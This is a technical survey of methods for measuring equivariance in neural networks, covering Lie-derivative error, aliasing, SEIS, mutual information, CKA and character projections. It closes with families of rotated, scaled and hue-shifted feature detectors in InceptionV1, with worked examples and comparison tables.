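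For example, suppose an encoder stretches the second coordinate of a point in the plane by 20%, so $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1,\ 1.2\,x_2)$. We expect rotating the input to rotate the output by the same angle. The encoder leaves our starting point, $(1, 0)$, unchanged.

- Rotating the point by 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) gives $(0.995,\ 0.0998)$.
- The encoder turns this into $(0.995,\ 0.1198)$.
- Rotating back by 0.1 radians gives $(1.002,\ 0.0199)$ instead of $(1, 0)$.

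The difference divided by 0.1 is about $(0.02,\ 0.199)$, and it approaches $(0,\ 0.2)$ as the angle shrinks. For a general point, the Lie derivative is $(0.2\,x_2,\ 0.2\,x_1)$. Its squared length is 0.04 everywhere on the unit circle, so the local equivariance error there is $0.04/2 = 0.02$.

The error depends on the scale of the outputs. Doubling every output would quadruple the error, even though the encoder would be no less equivariant in any useful sense.

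### Dividing the error among layers

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule. If a layer $h$ feeds into a layer $f$, then

$$\mathcal{L}(f \circ h)(x) = (\mathcal{L}f)(h(x)) + df_{h(x)}\,(\mathcal{L}h)(x).$$

The term $(\mathcal{L}f)(h(x))$ is the error that $f$ itself introduces. The other term is the error carried forward from $h$ through $f$. The matrix $df_{h(x)}$ in that term describes how $f$ stretches, shrinks or turns small changes. Applying the rule repeatedly splits a network's error into one contribution per layer. Gruver and colleagues compare the lengths of these contribution vectors, which they estimate from products with 100 random vectors.

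The lengths of the contributions need not add up to the length of the total. Suppose a second layer divides the second coordinate by 1.2, reversing the stretch in the example above. Together, the two layers leave every input unchanged, so the network is equivariant. But at the point $(1, 0)$, the first layer contributes $(0,\ 0.167)$ and the second contributes $(0,\ -0.167)$. These contributions cancel, even though each has length 0.167. A large contribution therefore doesn't prove that removing the layer's error would make the whole network more equivariant.

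### Aliasing

On a row of $N$ pixels, as on the steps of a cyclic group, waves with frequencies above $N/2$ look the same as waves with lower frequencies. On 8 pixels, for example, a wave with 7 cycles looks like a wave with 1 cycle. This is called *aliasing*.

Aliasing breaks equivariance because it turns a fast wave into a slow one that moves incorrectly when the image shifts. Suppose a row of 16 pixels contains a wave with 7 cycles and a layer keeps every second pixel. The remaining 8 pixels show a wave with 1 cycle. If the original image moves right by 1% of its width, this slow wave moves *left* by 7%. An equivariant layer would have moved it right by 1%.

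Gruver and colleagues prove a formula for the resulting error. Write $H_n$ for the strength of the wave with $n$ cycles and $\mathrm{Alias}(n)$ for the frequency that it appears to have afterwards, with a minus sign for waves that move backwards. For a single row, a layer that halves the resolution, and a shift at speed $v$, the squared length of the Lie derivative is

$$(2\pi v)^2 \sum_n |H_n|^2\,\big(\mathrm{Alias}(n) - n\big)^2.$$

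A wave with 3 cycles keeps its frequency and contributes nothing. The wave with 7 cycles appears as −1, so its factor is $(-1 - 7)^2 = 64$. The formula for two-dimensional images adds a similar term for vertical shifts. (For diagonal shifts, the horizontal and vertical effects can partly cancel, which their formula omits.)

Nonlinear functions can cause aliasing even when the resolution doesn't change, because they create higher-frequency waves. For example, squaring a wave with 3 cycles produces one with 6 cycles, which 8 pixels can't represent. Testing with whole-pixel shifts doesn't reveal this problem, because a function that acts on each pixel separately gives the same values after such a shift, only in different places. The error appears when the image moves by a fraction of a pixel and the software has to interpolate between pixels.

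### Results for image classifiers in 2022

Gruver and colleagues used the chain rule to compare how much error different layers contribute in several pretrained networks. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from nonlinearities and from layers that lower the resolution. In vision transformers, the first step, which cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, contributed the most error. The rest was spread over the other nonlinear parts, including attention. For the convolutional network ResNet-50, the breakdown was nearly the same for shifts, rotations and scaling, which supports the view that aliasing is a common cause.

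They then measured the error of 410 pretrained classifiers. More accurate models had smaller errors for shifts, rotations and shears, and larger models usually did too. Vision transformers were often more equivariant than convolutional networks, even though convolution has shift equivariance built in. But at equal accuracy, the two kinds of network did not differ significantly.

Blurring feature maps before lowering their resolution is a standard remedy for aliasing. It reduced the error of a ResNet-50, but larger models, more training data and better training methods could reduce it further. Some helpful training methods, such as blending pairs of training images, have no obvious connection to equivariance.

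Confidence may explain part of the link with accuracy. The error for whole classifiers uses their output probabilities, which change little when a network is nearly certain. With two classes, the same small change in the score before the final step changes a probability of 0.99 about 25 times less than a probability of 0.5. The squared error is then more than 600 times smaller, even if the hidden features respond equally strongly to the transformation. Accurate networks are often confident on ordinary photographs, so a small output error is weak evidence about how their hidden layers respond.

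Models can also rank differently when hidden layers are measured. Bruintjes and colleagues compared six models. In the hidden layers, the four convolutional networks scored higher for shifts and rotations than the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, a related network. But the vision transformer scored highest for rotations after the layer that averages over all positions. These findings are compatible with those of Gruver and colleagues, because a network can become nearly invariant at its output without having equivariant channels earlier. Six models are too few to say much about architectures in general, and whole-pixel shifts miss some effects of aliasing.

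### Data and architecture

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, asked whether invariance comes mainly from the architecture, from the training images or from *data augmentation*, the practice of adding altered copies of the images during training. They compared a convolutional network, ResNet18, with a vision transformer, before and after training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each transformation they computed

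$$\frac{b - d\big(f(x), f(gx)\big)}{b},$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance between the features of the original and transformed image, and $b$ is the same distance for two unrelated images, one of them transformed. The score is 1 for complete invariance and 0 if a transformed image is as far from the original as an unrelated image would be.

The transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than the ResNet18, even before training. Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in appearance, such as brightness, but less invariant to rotation and shear. Standard augmentation with random crops and flips improved invariance to shifts only slightly. The untrained ResNet18 was equivariant but not invariant to shifts, as expected from its convolutions.

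Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that the data are the main source of invariance. They looked for transformations that make two images of the same class more alike, and found that networks tended to become more invariant to these during training. Rotation, for example, made images more alike for many kinds of fabric, which have no usual way up. This evidence is suggestive, but the study didn't train networks on datasets with different amounts of variation, so it can't fully separate the effect of the images from the effect of training itself. The finding by Gruver and colleagues that more training data reduced the error is also consistent with this conclusion.

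### Small and large transformations

A zero Lie derivative can guarantee equivariance under large rotations too, because a large rotation is a succession of small ones. The deviation after a rotation by the angle $t$ is

$$\rho_2(g_t)^{-1}f(g_t x) - f(x) = \int_0^t \rho_2(g_s)^{-1}\,(\mathcal{L}f)(g_s x)\,ds.$$

The integral contains the derivative at every rotated image $g_s x$ along the way, but in practice researchers compute the derivative only at the images in their dataset. If those images are all upright, a classifier can have a tiny error on them and still fail on upside-down ones. The integral also doesn't cover mirror images, because no sequence of small rotations turns an image into its mirror image.

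Even the exact error at the starting point doesn't determine the error at larger angles. For the stretching encoder in the example, the true deviation for a point on the unit circle is $0.2\,|\sin t|$, while the Lie derivative predicts steady growth of 0.2 per radian.

| Rotation | Prediction from the Lie derivative | True deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| 30° | 0.105 | 0.100 |
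| 90° | 0.314 | 0.200 |
| 180° | 0.628 | 0 |

Gruver and colleagues acknowledge that their local error is only a proxy for equivariance under the whole group, and that full equivariance may not be desirable for extreme changes, such as moving an image by three quarters of its width. Shifts of up to 10 pixels gave similar trends across their models, so the local error is informative about moderate shifts. They found larger errors on test images than on training images, and still larger errors on medical images unlike the training data.

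Alternatively, we can average the deviation over the whole group. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) compares a network's outputs along an orbit with the part of those outputs that transforms exactly as expected. For the stretching encoder, that part stretches both coordinates by 10%. The remaining deviation is 0.1 for every point on the unit circle, so it doesn't depend on the starting orientation.

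Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small transformers to classify point clouds rotated by less than 90 degrees, then measured how much the predicted probabilities changed for rotations between 90 and 180 degrees. They ran similar tests with shifts and scalings larger than those in training. The networks remained approximately invariant in these new ranges, though shifts were the hardest case. For shifts, attention often focused on a single point of the cloud, and the network appeared to subtract that point's position from the others. Exact subtraction would work for a shift of any size, which helps explain why invariance can extend beyond the training range.

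Large transformations can also reveal numerical problems in networks that are equivariant by design. *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?* (2026) tests classifiers of particle collisions by transforming each input to match what an observer moving at a different speed would measure. Two equivariant transformers changed their outputs by less than 1% at moderate speeds, but the error grew as the speeds approached that of light, which the paper attributes to accumulated rounding errors. Under random transformations of this kind, two ordinary transformers changed their outputs by about 120% and 334%.

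### The local error in recent work

Aliasing is still a practical concern in designing vision transformers. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) uses a simplified form of attention to try to make the model invariant to shifts by fractions of a pixel. Many recent papers measure the error for a fixed list of group elements instead of using derivatives. *EquiVLA* (2026) averages the error over eight rotations for a model that controls robots. A version designed for equivariance had an error of 0.28, compared with 7.75 for the original. *REViT-v2* (2026) runs a similar test on a vision transformer with random weights, to separate the equivariance built into the design from any the network might learn.

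In *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025), Imamura, Nakamura and colleagues applied the Lie derivative to networks that separate a song into vocals, bass, drums and other sounds. Their transformation changes the number of samples per second in the recording, and the separated sounds should change in the same way. Because the error varied with the scale of the outputs, they divided the norm of the derivative by the norm of the output and took the logarithm of the ratio.

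Imamura and colleagues trained the networks at 32,000 samples per second and tested them at 8,000 and 16,000. Surprisingly, networks with a smaller error tended to lose more quality at the new rates. But for the component that decides which parts of the signal belong to which source, a larger error went with a larger loss of quality, even though they had measured the error only at the original rate.

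## Measuring equivariance without knowing the feature change

When an image turns, a classifier's output should stay the same, but nobody has specified what should happen in its hidden layers. Feature maps may move with the image, channels may permute, and pairs of features may rotate at some frequency, possibly all in the same layer. A researcher who tests for one of these changes and gets a large error can't tell whether the layer has no feature action or a different one. Fitting an affine map requires less guessing, but it needs many images and fails when the true rule isn't affine.

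There is some theoretical reason to expect hidden layers to have feature actions. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti et al., 2026) proves that if a whole network is equivariant, some choice of parameters gives the same function and makes every layer equivariant under some action on its features. The proof assumes that the parameters are identifiable, which roughly means that the function determines them up to harmless changes such as reordering the units. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for many networks, but it is still a conjecture for others. The theorem also assumes exact equivariance, which training rarely produces, and it does not specify the actions.

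Several recent measures therefore test a condition that must hold if a rule exists, without requiring the researcher to state or fit the rule. One such condition is that the features of the original and transformed images contain the same information.

### SEIS

Lin and colleagues published SEIS (subspace-based equivariance and invariance scores) in February 2026. It gives each layer one score for equivariance and another for invariance. The calculation for a convolutional layer has four steps.

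1. Compute the layer's features for a batch of images and for their transformed copies.
2. Arrange each set of features as a matrix with one row per position and one column for each channel of each image. A batch of 100 images and a layer with 64 channels give 6,400 columns.
3. Compare the main directions spanned by the rows of the two matrices. The better they line up, the higher the equivariance score.
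4. Compare the main directions spanned by the columns, which are the spatial patterns in the maps. The better these line up, the higher the invariance score.

To see why the rows indicate equivariance, let $X$ and $Y$ be the two matrices, and suppose the transformation moves the content of every map by the same linear rule $T$. Then $Y = TX$, so each row of $Y$ is a linear combination of the rows of $X$. If $T$ has an inverse, the two sets of rows span the same space. With two positions, for example, a mirror flip swaps the two rows without changing their span. The flip does change the maps, so the invariance score falls.

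Lin and colleagues checked the equivariance and invariance scores on cases with known answers by transforming a layer's maps directly. Unchanged maps scored close to 1 on both. After shifts, rotations and changes of scale, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score dropped sharply. A random baseline scored near zero on both.

They then trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The test transformations combined rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5% of the image, and scaling by up to 10%. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 in the early layers to 0.34 in the deepest. Both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the training data.

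In a second experiment, they compared training with and without similar transformations of the images. In the deepest layer, training with transformed images raised equivariance from 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from 0.28 to 0.41. The 0.28 seems to conflict with the earlier 0.34, since both values describe the deepest layer of a ResNet-18 after ordinary training, with the same optimisation settings and family of test transformations. The most likely explanation is that they come from separate training runs or different random transformations. The 0.06 gap is almost half the 0.13 gain in invariance that Lin and colleagues attribute to augmentation, so the exact size of that gain is uncertain. Its direction is more certain because ResNets of other depths showed similar trends.

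How equivariance changes with depth depends on the architecture and the task. In a larger ResNet trained on ImageNet, equivariance fell from 0.94 to 0.51. In a vision transformer, it began at 0.44, rose to 0.59 in the middle layers and ended at 0.47. In networks that label every pixel, equivariance can recover in the later layers if direct connections carry detailed features forward from earlier ones.

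These comparisons between architectures need caution because SEIS can miss changes that mix channels. Suppose an edge activates channel A before a quarter-turn and channel B afterwards. The strong responses move to different columns of the matrix, so the rows generally span a different space, although the change is only a swap of channels. Schlesinger and colleagues confirmed the problem in a *steerable* network, which is equivariant by design and whose channels mix when the image turns. SEIS detected a plain rotation of the feature maps, but when they applied the network's true feature action, the scores looked as if the information had been destroyed. A vision transformer stores position partly in its channels, so its low scores may have the same cause. SEIS also needs a grid of positions, so it can't be used on point clouds or on layers that have already averaged over all positions.

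### Mutual information for small sets of images

The first measure in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* works for any kind of feature action, but only when the features take few distinct values. Let $Y = f(x)$ be the features of a randomly chosen input and $Y' = f(gx)$ those of its transformed copy. The *entropy* $H(Y)$ is the average number of bits needed to identify the value of $Y$. The *mutual information* $I(Y;Y')$ is the number of those bits that one learns from seeing $Y'$. The *normalised mutual information* is

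$$\mathrm{NMI}(Y, Y') = \frac{2\,I(Y;Y')}{H(Y) + H(Y')}.$$

The score equals 1 exactly when $Y$ and $Y'$ determine each other. If the encoder is equivariant, the feature action maps $Y$ to $Y'$ and its inverse maps $Y'$ back to $Y$. The score must then be 1, so any lower score rules out equivariance.

Schlesinger and colleagues tested this on $4 \times 4$ images whose pixels are either black or white. Only $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ such images exist, so they could run a filter on every one and compute the score exactly. To reduce the number of distinct outputs, they marked each output pixel as high or low and counted the high ones in each quarter of the image. This leaves four numbers per image, and if the filter's output turns with the image, a quarter-turn of the image only cycles these numbers.

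| Rotation | Laplacian filter | Sobel filter |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.000 | 0.195 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 270° | 1.000 | 0.195 |

The Laplacian filter compares each pixel with its neighbours in all directions, so turning the image turns the output, and the score is always 1.

The Sobel filter compares the left side of each pixel's neighbourhood with the right side. After the image is rotated by a quarter-turn, the filter measures what were previously differences between top and bottom, and its original output contains little information about these. The original output has an entropy of 6.487 bits, and the output for the turned image provides 1.268 bits of information about it, so the score is 1.268/6.487 = 0.195. After a half-turn, left and right are swapped, so the response moves to the opposite side of the image and changes sign. No information is lost, so the score is 1. A measure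 that allowed only for rotation of the output would give a large error here because of the change of sign.

The method depends on counting high pixels by quarters. Schlesinger and colleagues estimated a chance level by pairing each image's output with the output for another image chosen at random. With the counts, the Laplacian filter has 486 distinct outputs, and randomly paired outputs share 0.8 of 7.3 bits. Without them, it has 45,707 distinct outputs, and random pairs share 14.4 bits. Most outputs then occur only once or twice, so almost any pairing looks like a rule. If every output were unique, random pairs would get a perfect score. The features of real layers hardly ever repeat exactly, so mutual information is of little use there.

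### What a score of 1 establishes

A score of 1 can be sufficient for equivariance if the question is only whether *some* feature action exists. Schlesinger and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient, which is right if one has a particular feature action in mind.

Suppose the score is 1 for every $g$ in the group, and the set of inputs is closed under the group, meaning that transforming any member gives another member. Then inputs in the set with equal features still have equal features after every transformation, which is the condition given earlier for a feature action to exist. The set of all 65,536 images is closed under quarter-turns, so the Laplacian filter's scores prove that its four counts have a feature action. The score at 90 degrees would have been enough, because repeating the rule for a quarter-turn gives the rules for the other two rotations.

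The argument fails for a set that is not closed, such as a collection of upright photographs. Suppose it contains $x_1$ with feature 1 and $x_2$ with feature 2. After a quarter-turn $g$, their features are 2 and 3, and after a half-turn they are 7 and 8. Each list of features determines the others, so these scores are 1. But $x_2$ and $gx_1$ both have feature 2, and a quarter-turn changes the feature of $x_2$ to 3 and that of $gx_1$ to 7, so no feature action can produce both changes.

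Even on a closed set, the action need not be linear or simple. The encoder that assigns a random serial number to every state of the grid world gets a perfect score for every group. Schlesinger and colleagues ran a similar test by randomly relabelling the outputs of the Laplacian filter, and the score stayed at 1 because relabelling destroys no information. Mutual information therefore shows whether a transformation rule exists, but not whether the rule helps us understand the network.

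### Centred kernel alignment for real layers

For real layers, Schlesinger and colleagues use centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, used to compare the features of different networks. In its simplest form, one subtracts the average feature vector from each set of features and then computes the inner product for every pair of images:

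$$K_{ij} = f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j), \qquad K'_{ij} = f(gx_i)\cdot f(gx_j).$$

CKA measures how closely the two tables of inner products match:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{ij} K_{ij}'^{\,2}}}.$$

Orthogonal maps, which include rotations, reflections and reorderings of the features, preserve inner products. CKA is therefore 1 for any orthogonal feature action. For example, the four edge detectors from the opening example might give two images the features $(5, 1, 3, 1)$ and $(2, 0, 0, 4)$, whose inner product, without centring, is $10 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 14$. A quarter-turn cycles the features to $(1, 5, 1, 3)$ and $(4, 2, 0, 0)$, and the inner product is still 14.

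Now suppose the network multiplies the fourth detector's output by ten. The inner product is then 410 before the turn and 14 after it. A matrix still describes the change exactly, but it is no longer orthogonal, and CKA drops below 1. A low CKA therefore doesn't rule out equivariance.

One could use a score that allows every invertible linear map, such as canonical correlation analysis, a standard way to compare two sets of variables. But the score becomes meaningless when a layer has more features than there are images, because some invertible matrix can then turn almost any set of feature vectors into any other. Kornblith and colleagues give this as a reason to allow only orthogonal maps. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, mention another. Batch normalisation applies an invertible linear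 map that changes how the network behaves, so it isn't clear that a similarity score should ignore such maps. This argument is good for comparing two networks but weaker for testing equivariance, where any invertible matrix is an acceptable feature change.

Schlesinger and colleagues defend the restriction by pointing out that any linear representation of a compact group becomes orthogonal after a suitable change of basis. They assume that a trained network's features are already close to such a basis. They also compare networks of the same architecture, where they expect departures from the assumption to largely cancel. This argument is reasonable for ranking networks, but a single value is still hard to interpret. For example, the Laplacian features with squares mentioned earlier are exactly equivariant, but their CKA was 0.74 instead of 1. The same features computed with the Sobel filter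 scored 0.007, so CKA still separated the two filters clearly.

A CKA of exactly 1 establishes more than an NMI of 1. It means that the two tables of inner products are proportional, so the transformed images' features are a rotated or reflected copy of the original features, apart from an overall change of scale and a shift. If the set of images is closed under the group, the transformed set contains the same images in a different order, so the scale and the average can't change. The features, measured from that average, then have a linear, orthogonal feature action.

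A CKA *near* 1 is much weaker evidence. In a network that is equivariant by design, Schlesinger and colleagues lowered the resolution of a layer's maps by keeping only some of the pixels, which causes aliasing. The relative error rose from the 0.134 reported earlier to 0.217. Blurring the maps before removing pixels reduced the error to 0.153. CKA barely changed, staying between 0.9989 and 0.9995. CKA is also 1 for an invariant layer, so a researcher who wants to distinguish invariance from other forms of equivariance also has to compare $f(x)$ with $f(gx)$ directly.

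### An exactly equivariant model in last place

Schlesinger and colleagues compared CKA with the local equivariance error on four networks for rotated point clouds. The local equivariance error uses the rate at which features deviate from an expected change. Lower values of both measures in the table should mean more equivariance.

| Network | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 1.00 | 0.000 |
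| Ordinary, trained on rotated data | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, trained without rotations | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The local equivariance error puts the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained network first.

The equivariant network does badly because the calculation uses a feature action that leaves the features unchanged, but in this network they rotate with the input. When a pair of features rotates at frequency 1, a small turn of the input by $t$ radians moves the pair by about $t$ times its length. The derivative is then as long as the pair, so the ratio of their lengths is 1. The measured value was 0.9999, as expected if all the features came in such pairs.

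The untrained network does well for a different reason. Its features hardly respond to any change of the input, including rotation. Their gradient with respect to the input was over 700 times smaller than in the other networks. A feature that varies between 9.99 and 10.01 has a tiny derivative compared with its size, regardless of how it varies within that range. CKA subtracts each feature's average first, so it compares only the variations.

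Outputs close to zero can cause the same confusion. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* follows a network that predicts the energy, forces and stress of groups of atoms. The equivariance error for one part of the stress rose during training, because the early predictions were close to zero and therefore trivially invariant. In another experiment, the error fell because the network had failed to learn its target and was predicting zeros. Researchers should therefore report any equivariance error together with a measure of how much the features vary.

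The comparison is somewhat unfair to the local equivariance error, which Gruver and colleagues designed for outputs whose transformation is known, such as class probabilities. It also changes their formula, dividing the length of the derivative by the length of the feature vector, whereas the original averages the squared length of the derivative and divides it by the number of outputs. The original formula would probably still give the untrained network a lower error, since the small gradient makes the derivative small. However, when Gruver and colleagues measured the error separately at each layer of a ResNet-50, they first applied batch normalisation, which removes each feature's average and equalises the spread. That would remove much of the untrained network's advantage, though they still considered layers of different types hard to compare. Normalisation doesn't help with the equivariant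 network, for which the researcher has to supply the right feature action. The comparison is a good reason not to guess the action in a hidden layer, but it doesn't undermine the results for classifiers.

LieGG, which uses gradients to find continuous transformations that leave a network's output unchanged, ranked all four networks correctly. But it assumes invariance too. When Schlesinger and colleagues applied it to an exactly equivariant layer whose features rotate, it found no symmetry.

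### Frequencies along an orbit

*How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* uses *character projections* to find which irreducible parts a layer's features contain, without needing to know the feature action. The method records a feature over the whole orbit of an input and measures how much of its variation follows each irreducible type. For quarter-turns, this is an ordinary Fourier transform of the feature's four values.

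In the opening example, the first edge detector gives 5, 1, 3 and 1 as the image turns. The mean of the squares of these values is 9, and the constant, alternating and rotating parts found earlier contribute to it as follows.

| Part | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $2.5^2 = 6.25$ | 69% |
| Frequency 2 (alternating) | $1.5^2 = 2.25$ | 25% |
| Frequency 1 (rotating) | $0.5$ | 6% |

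This method describes how features vary along an orbit, but it does not test for equivariance. Any four numbers can be split this way, including those from an encoder with no feature action. The method therefore works best together with a measure that shows whether a consistent rule exists.

The network for groups of atoms was trained on randomly rotated examples, and its outputs became nearly equivariant. The typical equivariance error was 10% of the prediction error for energies and 31% for forces. But its last hidden layer still contained a significant share of irreducible types that aren't needed for the outputs, and the final linear step filtered them out. So nearly equivariant outputs can come from hidden features with a more complicated mixture of types. Refitting only that final step, with a penalty for equivariance error, halved the equivariance error for stress and made the predictions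 less than 1% worse.

### The effect of data augmentation on hidden layers

Augmentation generally makes hidden layers more equivariant, especially the later ones. Schlesinger and colleagues tested this on six tasks: recognising images, colouring grey images, and predicting fluid flow and mechanical stress, the last two each on a grid and on a point cloud. They trained several ordinary architectures ten times each, with and without rotated examples. On most tasks, augmentation raised CKA in the last layer.

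Colouring images was the exception. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that this task depends more on texture than on position, though they did not test this. The explanation is plausible because grass is green whichever way up the photograph is, so a network might need little extra training to treat rotated images alike.

Lin and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 also support the general finding, as do their results for networks that label every pixel. In those networks, augmentation raised invariance from 0.09 to 0.18 at the narrowest layer and equivariance from 0.44 to 0.63 in a layer soon after it. However, the researchers used the same family of transformations for training and testing, so the gains may not extend to others.

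The type of augmentation also matters. Bruintjes and colleagues trained a ResNet-44 on small photographs and measured how its channels responded to shifts. Random crops, which shift the image, and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes, both raised equivariance in the middle and late layers. Horizontal flips had no significant effect, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered equivariance in the middle layers. As noted earlier, their training on rotated digits changed equivariance little before the last layers.

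Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a small transformer on 16 rotated copies of every point cloud. When they rotated clouds it had not seen, its attention weights, which set how much each point draws on each other point, hardly changed. These weights depend on products of the form $x_i^{\mathsf T}Bx_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the features of two points and $B$ is a learned matrix. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity, the products are proportional to inner products, which don't change when both features rotate together. A weaker condition is enough for exact invariance, since adding the same number to all the products for one point doesn't affect its weights. The features that pass through the layer can still rotate, so a layer can combine invariant weights with equivariant features.

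The number of transformed copies a transformer needs depends on the group. In the same study, a few copies were enough for shifts and changes of scale. Rotations required more, and combinations of these transformations were harder still. Linear maps that distort angles were the hardest, and even many copies did not bring the network's outputs close to invariance. These results concern the classifier's outputs, but they suggest that researchers may sometimes fail to find equivariance in hidden layers because the network was trained with too little augmentation for that group.

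### Comparison of the measures

| Measure | Assumes | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted affine map | an affine feature action and enough images | the rule itself, as a matrix | nonlinear feature actions |
| Best-matching channel | each new map matches a single old one | channels that exchange roles | mixtures of several channels |
| Local equivariance error | a known feature action and a continuous transformation | small deviations, including aliasing | any action other than the assumed one; nearly constant features look equivariant |
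| LieGG | an output that should stay the same | continuous transformations that leave the output unchanged | outputs that change equivariantly |
| SEIS | a grid of positions and a linear change across it | whether spatial information moves or stays in place | changes that mix channels |
| Normalised mutual information | few distinct outputs | any loss of information, whatever the feature action | whether the action is simple; uninformative when outputs rarely repeat |
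| CKA | a nearly orthogonal feature action | consistent changes in large layers, including mixed channels | other linear actions, aliasing, and the difference between equivariance and invariance |
| Character projections | a compact group and features along whole orbits | the share of each irreducible type | whether a feature action exists |

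## Finding features that are transformed copies of one another

A score or a fitted map for a whole layer doesn't show which individual features respond to a transformation. This was easy to see in the opening example, because the network had four rotated copies of one edge detector and a quarter-turn of the input moved each copy's response to the next. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes many families of transformed copies in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. The network's convolutional design guarantees copies of each detector at different positions, but the rotated, recoloured and mirrored copies came from training alone.

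### Ten curve detectors

The best-studied family consists of ten units in InceptionV1's fifth layer. Each responds most strongly to a curve in one orientation and gradually less as the curve rotates away from it. Olah and colleagues treat the ten responses at one image position as a list on which the cyclic group $C_{10}$ acts. Rotating the image about that position should shift the responses along the list.

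In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested this by rotating images that activate one of the units and recording how the others responded. Each unit's response formed a bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation, and as one unit stopped firing, another started. They also drew artificial curves to vary orientation and radius separately. Some of these simple drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference.

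The ten units match $C_{10}$ only approximately. Evenly spaced orientations would be 36 degrees apart, but the units' preferred orientations have two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller gaps at the bottom. Rotating by 36 degrees therefore can't take every unit's preferred curve exactly onto the next unit's. Barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius can also change a unit's response by several standard deviations.

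A turn by 10 degrees isn't in $C_{10}$, and it splits the response between neighbouring units. A linear rule could still give the new responses of ten evenly spaced copies from their old ones if their response curve were smooth enough to contain no frequency above 4. Ten samples would then determine every value in between, as with waves on a row of pixels.

### Families related by scale, hue and reflection

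| Transformation | Examples | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | curves, lines | mostly early layers |
| Scale | circles | small ones in early layers, large ones later |
| Hue | a spot of one colour surrounded by the opposite colour | up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Hue and rotation | one colour on one side, the opposite colour on the other | early layers |
| Reflection | dog snouts facing left or right, S-shaped curves | middle layers |

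A family of rotated features can repeat after less than a full turn. A line looks the same after a half-turn, so line detectors need to cover only 180 degrees, and detectors for cross-hatched textures need to cover only 90. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a family of units that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, and tests these units with rotated artificial images, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curves.

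The colour-contrast family shows how two transformations can interact. Suppose a unit responds to green on the left and purple on the right. Rotating the hue by 180 degrees swaps the two colours, and so does rotating the image by 180 degrees, so doing both leaves the preferred image unchanged. The family therefore can't represent hue and orientation as two independent circles. Its units also respond to combinations of hue and orientation, like those in the layer of 16 units discussed earlier, so the family by itself is entangled in the sense of Higgins and colleagues.

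Olah and colleagues point out that some families don't fit the definition of equivariance. In some, the network seems to lack one of the rotated copies. Others involve changes that don't correspond to any simple operation on the image, such as giving a dog a longer snout or replacing it with a human. Such families can still help a researcher understand a network, but there is no $g$ to put into $f(gx) = g\,f(x)$. The members of scale families also usually sit in different layers, so no transformation of a single layer's features can exchange them.

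### Weights that rotate with the features

The copies in a family also have matching connections to other layers. For example, InceptionV1 has units that combine the outputs of colour-contrast detectors to detect a green spot on a purple background, whatever the orientation of the image. To the right of the spot's centre, the image has green on the left and purple on the right, so the unit has a positive weight for the detector of that contrast at that position. Above the centre, it has a positive weight for the detector of purple above green. The weights for each contrast detector are a rotated copy of the weights for the detector at the next orientation.

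To see why the result doesn't depend on orientation, take four contrast detectors, a quarter-turn apart. Let $a_k(p)$ be the response of detector $k$ at position $p$, and $w_k(p)$ the weight it receives there. The spot detector computes

$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{3}\sum_p w_k(p)\,a_k(p).$$

If $R$ is a quarter-turn about the centre, the rotated weights satisfy $w_{k+1}(Rp) = w_k(p)$, where detector 0 follows detector 3. Rotating the image by $R$ moves each response to the next detector at the rotated position, so the new responses satisfy $a'_{k+1}(Rp) = a_k(p)$. Every product in the old sum occurs once in the new one, so $s$ stays the same.

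The reverse arrangement creates oriented features from orientation-free ones. For example, a detector for a fine pattern beside a coarse one takes positive input from fine-pattern detectors on one side and from coarse-pattern detectors on the other. Rotating these weights gives the detectors for other orientations.

When both layers contain oriented features, the weight between two of them depends on their relative orientation. If $T$ is a transformation of the features, then

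$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a)\to T(b)}.$$

Early curve detectors excite later ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation. If each layer had ten exact rotated copies of a curve detector, a researcher would need to understand only ten templates instead of 100 connections. Real circuits are less regular than this. Olah and colleagues chose four curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing for their illustration, and they warn that one member of a family may be wired slightly differently from the others.

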